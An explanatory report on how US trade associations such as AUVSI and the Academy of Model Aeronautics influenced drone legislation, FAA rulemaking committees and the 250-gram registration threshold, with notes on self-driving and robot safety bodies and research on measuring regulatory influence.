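# How trade associations have shaped safety rules for drones, autonomous vehicles and robots, and what this suggests for frontier AI

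## The associations, the rule-makers and how influence can be shown

A trade association is a membership body that represents the firms in an industry before legislators, regulators and the public. In the United States, trade associations have helped make the safety rules for drones, self-driving vehicles and robots. Their staff propose wording for bills, sit on committees that advise agencies, comment on draft regulations and meet White House officials. In robotics, an association manages the committee that writes the main safety standard. Coalitions do much of the same work. They are looser alliances that firms, associations and sometimes disability or user groups form around one policy aim. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now lobby through similar bodies, so the three older industries offer some evidence about what to expect from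 these bodies.

That evidence is easy to misread, because when an association asked for a rule and got it, the agency might have made the rule anyway.

### The associations and their interests

The industry founded the oldest drone association in 1972, during the Vietnam War, as the National Association of Remotely Piloted Vehicles. It is now the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI). According to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Gallery*, it served mainly military contractors before it turned to civilian regulation. *Advocacy* (2017), Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's list of drone groups, lists AUVSI as having more than 7,500 members from government, industry and academia.

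The Small UAV Coalition (2014) had a narrower base. It launched in October 2014 with eight founding members, including Amazon Prime Air, Google's Project Wing, the Chinese drone maker DJI and the camera company GoPro, and had support from lawyers at Akin Gump. The subtitle of its launch release mentioned "U.S. competitiveness", even though one of its founders was Chinese. In spring 2016, four of the eight founders, DJI, GoPro, Parrot and 3D Robotics, left to form the Drone Manufacturers Alliance, which focused on the consumer market (Dillow, 2016, *Drone Makers Create New Lobbying Group After Split From Google, Amazon*).

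Lisa Ellman and Gretchen West founded the Commercial Drone Alliance in the same year, according to its partner Commercial UAV Expo, a trade show. Unmanned Airspace's *Commercial Drone Alliance announces 2025 officers* lists officers from the delivery companies Zipline and Wing, the drone maker Skydio, several other firms and the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma. The Alliance's main cause has been flight beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS), which delivery and remote inspection both depend on.

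Hobbyists far outnumber all of these. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, founded in 1936, had more than 180,000 members in October 2015, according to a witness biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2015). Its members mostly wanted to keep flying model aircraft under the Academy's own safety code.

Several groups of pilots and operators have often opposed the drone companies, because their members share low airspace with drones. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) is a union of airline crews, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) represents private pilots, and Vertical Aviation International (VAI), called Helicopter Association International (HAI) until 2024, represents helicopter operators. The two sides do have ties. Michael Robbins, AUVSI's president in 2025, had earlier run government affairs at ALPA.

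The main trade association for self-driving vehicles began in April 2016 as the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, formed by Ford, Volvo, Google, Uber and Lyft. It hired David Strickland, formerly of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, as its counsel and spokesman (Brasuell, 2016, *Self-Driving Cars Have Their Own Lobby Now*). In 2022 the coalition became the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA). The carmakers' general association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, was formed in 2020 by merging two older groups, and self-driving is only one of its concerns. The two associations want many of the same things but with different urgency, because carmakers earn their money from cars that people drive, while delay can put a company out of business if its only product is a driverless service.

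The Association for Advancing Automation (A3) represents robot makers, the integrators who install robots in factories, and the firms that use them. It absorbed the Robotic Industries Association, founded in 1974.

Splits like the one in the Small UAV Coalition are common. Shatilov (2026), in *Behind the Scenes of Regulation*, used a language model to code what businesses asked for across 318 federal rules, and found that commercial interests diverged in 38.5% of the rules and directly opposed one another in 7.6%. Even so, businesses asked for looser requirements in 62.6% of the comments he coded and stricter ones in only 3.1%. An association's public position is therefore usually a compromise among its members, and it tends to favor less regulation.

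### Who makes the rules

Congress and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hold nearly all the power over airspace. The FAA certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and sets the conditions under which a drone may fly. States and cities keep some say over land use, privacy and policing on the ground. So an association that wants a drone rule changed can concentrate on Washington.

Federal and state governments both regulate road vehicles. NHTSA sets standards for the design and performance of new vehicles, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against those standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. The states license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic and insurance law. Both levels can claim authority over a self-driving system because it is vehicle equipment that also does the driver's job. The associations have therefore lobbied state governments while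 asking Congress for preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law.

Factory robots have no equivalent of the FAA, and no federal agency approves them before sale. The workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), has no standard specific to robots and relies on general duties and machinery rules. The detailed requirements come from consensus standards, which committees of interested parties write under set voting rules. These standards bind a company only where a law or contract makes them binding.

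### From statute to final rule

A federal agency can write a rule only if a statute gives it the power to do so. Congress sometimes orders the agency to use that power, but often only permits it to. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019), a research review, cites work by West and Raso in which Congress had specifically mandated fewer than half of the rules studied. Businesses, trade associations and other outside interests usually prompt the rest.

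The agency then drafts the rule. It may publish an early notice asking for views, and the FAA may charter an aviation rulemaking committee (ARC) of outside organisations to recommend what the rule should contain. If the draft is significant, for instance because it would affect the economy by $100 million a year, it goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews major regulations. The agency then publishes a proposed rule, on which anyone may comment. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the agency to consider the comments but not to follow them. OIRA reviews the rule again before it becomes final and gains the force of law. Courts can strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily or failed to answer serious objections, so agencies have a legal reason to discuss comments at length even when they reject them.

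OIRA officials meet outside parties who ask for a meeting, and since 1993 they have had to log these meetings publicly. DRONELIFE reported that the Commercial Drone Alliance met OIRA in June 2018 about flights over people. Members of the public rarely attend these meetings. In Shatilov's data, individuals were the largest group of commenters but attended none of the OIRA meetings. For 69.8% of the rules, at least one organisation both commented and attended a meeting.

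### What counts as evidence of influence

A claim that an association shaped a rule should meet three conditions. First, a record of the association's request predates the text. Second, the text closely matches the request. Third, the other likely explanations can be ruled out: that the agency already held the view, that the statute left it no choice, that groups with quite different interests asked for the same thing, or that an accident or a new administration changed everyone's views at the same time.

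Much of the evidence usually offered for influence does not connect an association's request to a provision in a rule. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2016), a critic of the process that wanted enforceable privacy rules, obtained documents recording regular contact between federal officials and members of the Small UAV Coalition in the run-up to the government's drone policy. The documents are useful evidence of access, but they do not by themselves make that connection. The literature on older industries has the same weakness. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it created could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars quoted the letter for decades as proof that the railroads controlled their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing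 Regulatory Capture*, point out that it is only a prediction by an interested party.

A change in the text also shows little on its own, because agencies often change their drafts. Leahey states his finding in his title, *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) matched comments to individual obligations in Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules and found that most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

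Borrowed wording is better evidence of influence, but it is rarer. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted policy feedback, sampled 1,000 pairs of a comment and a provision that the agency had altered or added, and used a language model to label them. In 13.8% of the pairs, the final rule used specific phrasing from the comment that was not in the proposed rule. In 35.4%, the agency had rejected the suggestion. New provisions contained commenters' phrasing more often (26.0%) than amended ones (10.8%), which suggests that the best place to look for borrowed wording is in paragraphs that first appear in the final rule.

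*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) describes a case involving an asthma drug. During OIRA's review of a Food and Drug Administration rule, a pharmaceutical interest gave officials a document whose first substantive paragraph requested a later effective date for the drug. The final rule delayed the date by a year, and no public interest group had lobbied on the rule. The request came before the change and specifically matched it, but outsiders cannot tell whether the agency had its own reasons for the delay, and Haeder and Yackee call the case only suggestive.

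The three conditions will miss some influence. A phone call leaves no record, and a rule that an association stopped early leaves no text to compare. The test therefore gives something closer to a minimum than an estimate of total influence.

### What studies of business influence have found

The usual starting point is *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), which analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not, and that this influence grew with the share of comments that came from business. Earlier studies had found little such effect. In a separate study of 40 rules from four agencies, human coders recorded what each comment asked for and how the rule changed between draft and final text, and Yackee found that the two corresponded strongly.

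Haeder and Yackee used software to measure how much the text of the 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011 changed during review. Outside groups had lobbied on 126 of these rules, which changed by 18.4% on average, with a median of 11%. Each additional meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with a further 2.3 percentage points of change. They found no statistically significant effect for meetings with only public interest groups.

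That last result is easy to overstate, because the estimate for public interest groups was larger, at about 5 points per meeting, though its margin of error was too wide to distinguish it from zero. The study also measures how much the text changed, not whether the change loosened or tightened the rule. Haeder and Yackee say that the association may or may not be causal.

Newer studies with finer measurement reach more cautious conclusions. Fan and Yao examined 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, against 51.5% of the others. Within a single rulemaking, however, the difference was smaller and statistically inconclusive, so agencies may simply rewrite more in the rulemakings that draw more comments. Where organisations supplied most of the comments on an obligation, the changes tended to be editorial, although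 Fan and Yao had to guess from the comments' titles which ones came from organisations. Love's study of 854 federal rules, as summarised by Fan and Yao, found that agencies made no responsive change to the binding text for about two-thirds of the comments they cited.

The research closest to drones and cars covers 36 rules of the Department of Transportation, which includes both the FAA and NHTSA. Yackee and her colleagues studied these rules, which had all begun with an early notice, along with almost 500 comments. They found signs that the first commenters shaped what the department proposed and prevented rules they did not want. If that holds for drones and vehicles, the formal comment period is late to start looking for influence, and the committees and conversations before the proposal deserve more attention.

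Together, these studies make it likely that business lobbying changes some federal rules. They do not show how often it does, and they cannot show whether it changed any particular rule.

### Capture or useful knowledge

If an association did shape a rule, its influence has two standard interpretations, which lead to very different views of whether anything went wrong.

Capture theory holds that regulation comes to serve the regulated industry. The economist George Stigler gave it its best-known form in 1971 and encouraged researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss think this made capture far too easy to diagnose. One of their examples is OSHA's cotton dust standard, which large textile firms stopped trying to change once they had paid to comply. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that the firms valued the standard as a barrier to new competitors.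 Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of passing anything through Congress, or public support would also explain why the firms stopped. Their own definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, requires that regulation turn away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

The competing explanation is that agencies need what industry knows. A regulator with no experience of drone delivery has to learn about battery failures, and the firms that fly the drones have the data. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former EPA regulators who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. The paper's own results fit this explanation less well. In 2,664 comments on federal AI dockets, firms cited fewer sources than universities,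 government bodies or civil society groups did in comments of the same length. Trade associations cited 1.67 times as many sources as single firms, and 3.33 times as many legal sources, but did not differ significantly from them on research articles. So in public comments at least, associations seem to supply legal argument more than science. Citations are a rough measure, though, since a firm's most useful knowledge may be test data it has never published.

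Both readings can be true of the same rule. In the formal model in *Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016), an industry can spend money on two kinds of activity, one that only shifts the regulator's preferences and one that also produces information that improves the rule. The industry produces this information because it might win the regulator over, so a regulator whom nobody could sway would learn less. In the model, politicians do best by appointing a regulator who starts out more sceptical of the industry than they are but can be persuaded by good information.

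In practice, the readings differ over whether the rule ended up worse for the public than it would otherwise have been. Engstrom (2013) points out that any claim of capture needs a view of what the public interest is and a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests taking the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works fairly well for NHTSA, because the stated purpose of its founding law is to reduce crashes, deaths and injuries. It works less well where an association helped to write the statute, since the law's aims may then already include part of what the industry wanted.

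## How associations got their wording into aviation law

Congress can decide a safety question before the FAA has finished studying it. It can set a deadline for the agency to allow something, let companies start before the rules are ready, or forbid the agency from regulating an activity. The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 did all three for drones, and both AUVSI and the Academy of Model Aeronautics claimed some of the credit.

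Aviation bills suit this kind of lobbying because Congress has to renew the FAA's authority every few years, and the bills that do so are long. The 2012 Act was a $63 billion, four-year bill that ended a run of 23 temporary extensions (Hanson 2012, *Congress Acts to Protect Aeromodeling*). Its drone provisions filled a few pages, and at least some members of Congress gave them little thought. *Second Thoughts in Congress About Domestic Drones*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Representative Michael Burgess of Texas, who recalled "this very simple language" on drones. "None of us really thought that was much of a problem," he said, but constituents were now complaining about privacy.

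### What the 2012 Act decided

Section 332 of the Act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 658, FAA Reauthorization and Reform Act of 2012* (2012), gave the Secretary of Transportation 270 days to draw up a plan, in consultation with the drone industry, to "safely accelerate" the integration of civil drones into the national airspace. The plan had to provide for integration by 30 September 2015. The Secretary also had to publish a final rule for small drones (under 55 pounds) within 18 months of sending the plan to Congress. The Act did not define integration, so people could later disagree about whether the FAA had achieved it. But it did settle that civil drones would share the airspace with other aircraft, and left the FAA to work out how.

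Section 333 let companies start flying before the plan and the rule were finished. It gave the Secretary 180 days to determine whether certain drones could do so safely. The Secretary had to consider, among other things, a drone's size, weight and speed, how close it would fly to airports and populated areas, and whether the operator would keep it in sight. The Secretary also had to decide whether such drones needed an airworthiness certificate, the FAA's approval that an individual aircraft is fit to fly. Fox News reported in 2015 that the FAA was granting limited commercial permissions case by case while it finished the general rule. Section 333 therefore left the safety judgement with the FAA, but the agency had to make it earlier and with less experience of commercial flights.

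### AUVSI's "word-for-word" claim

Days after Congress passed the Act, the journalist Lee Fang published an AUVSI slide presentation on the website Republic Report. AMERICAblog's *Drone Industry wrote the legislation governing domestic drone use* (2012) and Promethean Post (2012) reprinted the key passage. On one slide, AUVSI claimed that the only changes to the drone section of the House bill had come at its request, and added: "Our suggestions were often taken word-for-word." The statement covers changes to the House bill, not the Senate's provisions or the final compromise, but Fang took it as a claim to have written the Act's whole expansion of domestic drone use.

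The table below compares successive bills to help test it. The first column comes from U.S. Congress' *H.R. 915* (2009), the second from the next House bill, as given in UAS Vision's *FAA Reform Act*, and the third from the Congressional Record. "Sense and avoid" means a drone's ability to keep a safe distance from other aircraft.

| | House bill, 2009 | House bill, February 2011 | Act, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
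| Integration deadline | 30 September 2013 | 30 September 2015 | 30 September 2015 |
| Industries consulted on the plan | Aviation | Aviation and drones | Aviation and drones |
| Sense and avoid | Any commercial drone | Commercial drones, "if necessary for safety purposes" | Any civil drone |
| Definition of a small drone | None | Under 55 pounds | Under 55 pounds |
| Early permission (later Section 333) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

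Between 2009 and 2011 the drone industry gained a formal say in the plan, the bill gained a definition of small drones, and the sense-and-avoid requirement became conditional. These changes would all have suited AUVSI, and the 55-pound definition also appears on another of its slides, so the comparison is consistent with AUVSI's claim. The comparison also limits that claim, because the early permission route was already in the 2009 bill. NATA's *House Introduces FAA Reauthorization Act Of 2009* (2009), a notice from an association of aviation businesses, describes that bill as nearly identical to one from 2007. AUVSI may have had a hand in the older text too, but it does not claim that on the slide.

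It is also unclear which changes AUVSI meant, because the House kept amending the bill after February 2011. By 22 March, the text that the House Rules Committee (2011) posted had a new section on four test ranges for drones. The committee's summary of amendments lists further drone changes among the "technical corrections" offered by John Mica, the bill's sponsor.

When House and Senate negotiators merged their bills, they dropped the conditional wording on sense and avoid, the change that mattered most for safety. The final text again called for the capability in any civil drone. If AUVSI had requested the softer version, its success in the House did not carry over to the compromise.

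The slide meets few of the conditions for showing influence. AUVSI made the claim after the event and did not reproduce its suggestions, so nobody can compare them with the bill. Drafters could have found similar ideas elsewhere, since an FAA advisory committee had already made recommendations on small drones in 2009. Associations also have a reason to exaggerate to an industry audience, because they depend on members who want results. But the claim is specific, and AUVSI's own members could have known if it was badly wrong. AUVSI probably supplied some of the House wording, though the slide does not show which clauses, or whether the House would have written something similar anyway.

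### The ban on rules for model aircraft

The Academy of Model Aeronautics got its main provision into law through the Senate bill. The House bill had no clause on model aircraft, while the Senate bill exempted most models flown for recreational or academic use from any FAA drone rules. House and Senate negotiators kept the exemption but narrowed it to hobby flying. They also required fliers to give way to manned aircraft and to notify airports within five miles, and preserved the FAA's power to act against people who endangered other aircraft.

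The result was Section 336, which barred the FAA from issuing "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" if the flight met certain conditions, including that the operator followed the safety guidelines of a "nationwide community-based organization". The negotiators said this meant a membership association that represents aeromodelers, gives them safety guidelines, works with schools and government, and speaks for them to agencies. The Academy fits every part of that description. Hanson, who handled its government affairs, told members that Congress had protected flying under "a safety program such as AMA's". Congress had in effect made following a private association's safety code a condition of exemption from federal rules.

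The clause fits the Academy more closely than anything in the House bill's drone section does, but Congress may have been writing existing FAA practice into law. The FAA had relied on voluntary guidelines for model aircraft since 1981. In *Taylor v. Huerta*, the case that later tested the ban, Judge Brett Kavanaugh (2017) wrote that Section 336 codified this hands-off approach. But the Academy was worried because the FAA was preparing its first rule for small drones, and the clause protected it against a change in the agency's approach. Hanson called the provision "a monumental achievement" but warned members that they would still need to comment on that rule.

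The FAA changed its mind as small drones became popular and reports of safety incidents increased. In December 2015 it issued a rule requiring hobbyists to register if their drones weighed between 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and 55 pounds. Owners had to give their names and addresses, pay $5 and mark their aircraft with an identification number. Those who did not register risked fines or up to three years in prison. About 760,000 hobbyists had registered by the time of the ruling, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*.

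John Taylor, a hobbyist from the Washington area, challenged the rule and argued the case himself. The FAA replied that federal law had always required aircraft to be registered, so it was only ending its past leniency towards models. The court answered that a registration system with new fees and penalties for people who had never had to deal with the FAA was plainly a new rule. The FAA also argued that registration would improve safety. Kavanaugh accepted that it might, but held that this could not override the statute's text. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," he wrote. In May 2017 the court struck down the rule as it applied to model aircraft.

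The opinion quotes the ban and the definition of a model aircraft but does not discuss the condition of following a community organisation's guidelines. The Academy had won an exemption built around organised flying clubs, and the court applied it to everyone who flew for fun, including the many new owners who had never joined a club.

Congress reversed the result within seven months. In that December's defense authorization act, it ordered that the registration rule "shall be restored to effect" (quoted by Rupprecht Law, the firm of a lawyer who had also challenged the FAA). The court noted the reversal in a later case (D.C. Circuit, 2018).

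The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 then repealed Section 336. Hobbyists kept an exemption from the rules for commercial operators, but now had to register, pass a knowledge test, and get permission to fly in controlled airspace. They still had to follow a community organisation's guidelines, but the organisation had to develop these in coordination with the FAA. The law also allowed the agency to require hobbyists' drones to broadcast their identity and position in flight, a requirement known as Remote ID. AUVSI welcomed the bill's drone provisions, even though they ended the arrangement the Academy had celebrated six years earlier.

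The ban protected the Academy for about six and a half years. But it rested on a judgement about hobby flying that Congress had made before the boom in consumer drones, and the FAA could not revise that judgement when the facts changed. It is hard to tell whether this made anyone less safe, because registration by itself does little to stop a careless pilot.

### Deadlines and the dates achieved

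AUVSI's gains from the Act were mostly deadlines. Its list of the Act's main drone provisions, published in Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2012), included the 2015 integration deadline and a requirement that small drones be allowed to fly within 27 months. According to sUAS News' *AUVSI Presses DOT to Release Small UAS Proposed Rule* (2012), AUVSI's president wrote to the Secretary of Transportation on 4 May 2012, less than three months after President Obama signed the Act, citing the new law and asking him to speed up the small-drone proposal. Werfelman's *Joining In* (2012) reported that the FAA was expected to publish the proposal that year, but the agency did not do so until February 2015. The final rule, known as Part 107, allows small drones to fly within the operator's sight and took effect on 29 August 2016, according to AUVSI.

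The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 repeated the approach for flight beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS). Section 930 was the Act's most important section for drone operators, according to Magill's *FAA Directed to Devise Final Rule for BVLOS Flights Within 20 Months* (2024). It gave the FAA four months to propose a "performance-based" BVLOS rule, meaning one that sets the results a system must achieve instead of prescribing its equipment. The bill passed the House by 387 to 26 and the Senate by 88 to 4, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA Reauthorization Act "will speed BVLOS, AAM authorizations"* (2024).

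| Requirement | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Final rule for small drones (2012 Act) | August 2014 at the latest, if the plan was on time | In effect 29 August 2016 |
| Integration of civil drones (2012 Act) | 30 September 2015 | Small-drone rule still unfinished |
| Proposed BVLOS rule (2024 Act) | 16 September 2024 | Published 7 August 2025 |
| Final BVLOS rule (2024 Act) | 7 December 2026 | Under OIRA review on 3 December 2026 |

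The deadline for the final rule was later than many people first expected. In October 2024, members of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2024) wrote to the FAA that the law required a final rule within 20 months of enactment, or by January 2026. But *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the text of the law, which gives the FAA 16 months from the day it publishes the proposal. Because the FAA published the proposal nearly eleven months late, it also gained nearly eleven months to issue the final rule.

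A statutory deadline helps an association even when the agency misses it, mainly because the agency can no longer decline to make a rule. After 2024, pilots' groups that disliked routine BVLOS flight could argue about the rule's conditions, but they needed a new act of Congress to stop the FAA from writing the rule. The deadline also gives the association and its allies grounds to complain about delay. Committee members did so within weeks of the first missed BVLOS deadline, and Robbins, AUVSI's president, later included Section 930 among the slow-moving provisions he urged a House subcommittee to watch. In 2015, with the integration deadline about to pass, his predecessor asked Congress to use the next FAA bill to speed up commercial drone use.

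It is much harder to show that the deadlines made the FAA faster. The agency had been working on small drones since 2008, before Congress set any deadline, and it proposed the BVLOS rule only after a new administration had taken office. Deadlines are also harder to enforce than the model aircraft ban. The FAA broke that ban by issuing a rule, which a court could strike down, but if the agency misses a deadline, someone would have to ask a judge to order it to act.

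Some of the delay may also reflect safety problems that a deadline could not solve. Section 930 required the FAA to publish a rule, but the rule could not work until the agency solved how to keep drones and manned aircraft from colliding. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on how the two would detect each other and which should give way. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

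## How FAA advisory committees write the first draft

After Congress tells the FAA to make a rule, the agency still has to decide what the rule should say. For drones, it has often asked an aviation rulemaking committee (ARC) before publishing a proposal. Between 2015 and 2022, four of these committees dealt with drone registration, flights over people, Remote ID and BVLOS flight. Committee members usually give their views even earlier than the first commenters, whose influence on transport rules Yackee and her colleagues studied.

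### From charter to report

The FAA's administrator creates a committee by signing a charter, which sets its task and deadline and can settle much in advance. According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Beyond Visual Line-of-Sight (BVLOS) Operations Aviation Rulemaking Committee*, the BVLOS committee's purpose was to recommend requirements that would "normalize" BVLOS flight in a safe, scalable and economically viable way. Members could argue about the conditions, but the FAA had already decided that such flights should become routine.

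The FAA then chooses the members. Most outside panels that advise federal agencies fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires a fair balance of viewpoints and, in most cases, public meetings. Congress exempted the FAA's rulemaking committees from that law. The agency often invites a wide range of groups anyway, but the meetings are usually private.

Members generally divide into working groups, which send draft recommendations to the chairs, and the whole committee meets to discuss successive drafts. Industry members run much of this process. Sean Cassidy of Amazon Prime Air and Eileen Lockhart of Air Methods, an air ambulance company, chaired the BVLOS committee, and an FAA official served as the agency's representative.

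At the end, each member of the BVLOS committee filled in a ballot to concur, concur with exceptions, or not concur. Those who did not concur had to write a letter of dissent. The ballots and letters make up the FAA's *Statement of Concurrence / Non-Concurrence* (2022). Other committees have left less of a record. The 2015 Registration Task Force, for example, voted often during its meetings but did not publish how each member voted.

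The FAA can ignore a committee's recommendations. In the *RTF ARC Recommendations Final Report* (2015), the drone registration task force acknowledged that the agency could use "all, some, or none" of its recommendations. But the FAA skipped the usual proposed rule for registration, putting the rule into force in December 2015 and asking for comments afterwards. Apart from a short request for information in October, the task force was therefore the main way for outsiders to affect the text.

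Outsiders can learn little about how a committee reached its conclusions. The FAA's page for the BVLOS committee lists a charter, a membership list, the final report and two appendices, but no minutes. Most available detail about how that committee's text changed comes from members who lost the argument.

### Three days in November 2015

The Department of Transportation announced on 22 October 2015 that hobbyists would have to register their drones. The FAA interviewed the members of the new task force over the next week, brought them together from 3 to 5 November, and received their report by 21 November.

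Twenty-five organisations had seats. Eight were companies with a direct stake in making or using drones, including DJI, GoPro, Parrot and Amazon Prime Air. Three were retailers: Walmart, Best Buy and Amazon's retail arm. Three were associations for the drone and consumer electronics industries, including AUVSI and the Small UAV Coalition. Six represented manned aviation, including ALPA, AOPA and HAI. The Academy of Model Aeronautics represented hobbyists. The other four were associations of airport executives, state aviation officials, police chiefs and aerial surveyors. No privacy group took part. At least six of the Small UAV Coalition's eight founders had their own seats in addition to the coalition's, which shows how a few firms can gain extra representation when an agency invites both companies and their associations.

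The members accepted that they could not debate whether the Secretary should require registration or had the legal power to do so. This mattered most to the Academy, whose strongest argument was the ban on rules for model aircraft. Taylor later won in court on that argument.

Within those limits, the members had useful knowledge. The FAA wanted to know whether every drone had a serial number and how much of a burden registering customers at the point of sale would be for shops. Some members thought point-of-sale registration would achieve the best compliance. The majority concluded that the FAA could not require it, because the agency has authority over flying aircraft but not over selling them. That conclusion suited the three retailers, but it was also a plausible reading of the statute, so their presence may have made no difference.

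The task force recommended that each owner register once, online and for free, and put a single number on every drone they owned. If the law required a fee, the members suggested a tenth of a cent. They also wanted a new, milder scale of penalties, because the existing one had been meant for drug traffickers and tax evaders. The FAA accepted the single number but kept a fee and the threat of prison. It also accepted the recommendation that has lasted longest, to exempt any drone weighing 250 grams (0.55 pounds) or less.

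### The 250-gram calculation

The members wanted a limit that owners could easily understand, so they chose weight over speed or range. They then asked how heavy a drone could be before it became too dangerous to people below.

A falling object stops accelerating when air resistance equals its weight. The task force assumed a drone measuring 10 by 20 centimetres, which gives an area of 0.02 square metres, with a drag coefficient of 0.3 and air of 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre. For a drone of mass *m*, the terminal velocity *V* then follows from:

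m × 9.81 = ½ × 1.225 × 0.02 × 0.3 × V²

The energy of the impact is ½mV². The members took their injury threshold from a 2012 report by the research organisation MITRE, which relied on a British defence ministry study. By that estimate, an object with 80 joules of energy has a 30% chance of killing a person it strikes on the head. At 80 joules, the two equations give a mass of about 245 grams and a speed of nearly 26 metres per second. The task force rounded the mass to 250 grams.

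The answer depends heavily on the drag coefficient. A value of 0.3 is about that of a modern car, and a tumbling quadcopter with exposed arms and propellers would probably have more drag. With a coefficient of 0.6, the same calculation gives about 350 grams.

Next, the task force estimated how often a drone of this kind would kill someone. It multiplied the rate at which drones fail by the chance that a falling drone hits a person outdoors, and then by the chance that the blow is fatal:

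P = (1 / MTBF) × (S<sub>drone</sub> / S<sub>person</sub>) × (n × S<sub>person</sub> / S<sub>ground</sub>) × EF × P<sub>lethal</sub>

MTBF is the mean time between failures, which the members set at 100 hours. The S terms are the areas of the drone, a person and the ground, and n is the number of people on that ground. The members assumed a dense city of 10,000 people per square mile, or 0.0039 per square metre. EF is the share of people who are outdoors and exposed, which they put at 0.2, and P<sub>lethal</sub> is the 0.3 from the injury figure. The area of a person appears once above the line and once below it, so it cancels and leaves:

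P = (0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3) / 100 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per flight hour

That is about one death in 21 million hours of flight. The task force compared this with the acceptable risk for airlines, about 10⁻⁹, and the actual risk in general aviation (private and other non-airline flying), about 5 × 10⁻⁵. It judged the drone figure, which lies between the two, reasonable.

The 100 hours was an assumption, and the result changes in proportion to it:

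| Assumed time between failures | Deaths per flight hour | One death in |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 minutes | 5 × 10⁻⁵ (the general aviation figure) | 20,000 hours |
| 10 hours | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 million hours |
| 100 hours (task force) | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 21 million hours |
| 1,000 hours | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 214 million hours |
| 4,680 hours | 10⁻⁹ (the airline figure) | 1 billion hours |

A drone could fall from the sky every six minutes and still meet the general aviation standard, but to meet the airline standard it would have to run for more than six months without a failure. The calculation can therefore lead to almost any conclusion, depending on which kind of flying drones are compared with. Some members asked why drones should ever have to be safer than general aviation.

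Cancelling the area of a person also lowers the estimated risk, because the formula then treats people as points on the ground, and a drone hits someone only if that point lies directly beneath it. If a head is 20 centimetres square when seen from above, a drone of 10 by 20 centimetres touches it whenever the drone's centre falls inside a rectangle of 30 by 40 centimetres. That rectangle has six times the area that the task force used, so the estimated risk rises sixfold, to about one death in 3.6 million hours. Other assumptions overstate the risk, since the members imagined drones flying over crowded cities even though the FAA prohibited flights over bystanders.

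Weight hardly affects this second calculation. Under the task force's other assumptions, even a drone 30 centimetres square that killed everyone it hit would cause about one death in 1.4 million hours, which is still about 70 times safer than general aviation. The 250-gram figure therefore came from the injury threshold. The members chose a 30% chance of death from a blow to the head, then used the formula to check that the result looked tolerable.

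The committee left out collisions with aircraft because it had no data on what a drone does to an engine, a propeller or a rotor. The manned aviation groups objected that this was the data needed. Other members cited 25 years of bird strike records, in which small and medium birds, averaging four pounds, had very rarely caused fatal accidents, and wanted the FAA to choose a weight with a similar risk. Some members opposed exempting any drones. Others noted that foreign regulators had set or were considering limits of one or two kilograms, and worried that registering toys would discredit the system.

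The 250-gram limit is one of the clearest cases of outsiders influencing a provision through these committees. The FAA had asked whether any drones should be exempt but had not suggested a weight, and weeks later it adopted the committee's number. However, it is a poor example of influence by the drone industry, because firms that wanted a limit closer to the weight of a bird did not get one.

### How the number spread

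The members foresaw that the FAA might reuse their limit. They all agreed that it was for registration only, and that the agency should not base operating restrictions or categories on it in later rules "unless safety concerns require the FAA to take appropriate action".

Less than five months later, in April 2016, another committee used the same 250-gram threshold. The FAA had convened the Micro UAS committee to advise on flights over people, and it recommended four categories of drone based on the risk of injury. The lowest-risk category was for drones of 250 grams or less, which the committee considered safe enough to fly over people without any test of how badly they might hurt someone.

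The FAA kept the number in at least three rules:

- The registration rule of December 2015 uses it as the lower limit for hobby drones.
- The 2021 rule on flights over people puts drones of 0.55 pounds or less in its lowest category, provided that they have no exposed rotating parts that could cut skin.
- The 2021 Remote ID rule applies to drones that need registration, so a hobbyist whose drone is under the limit does not have to broadcast anything.

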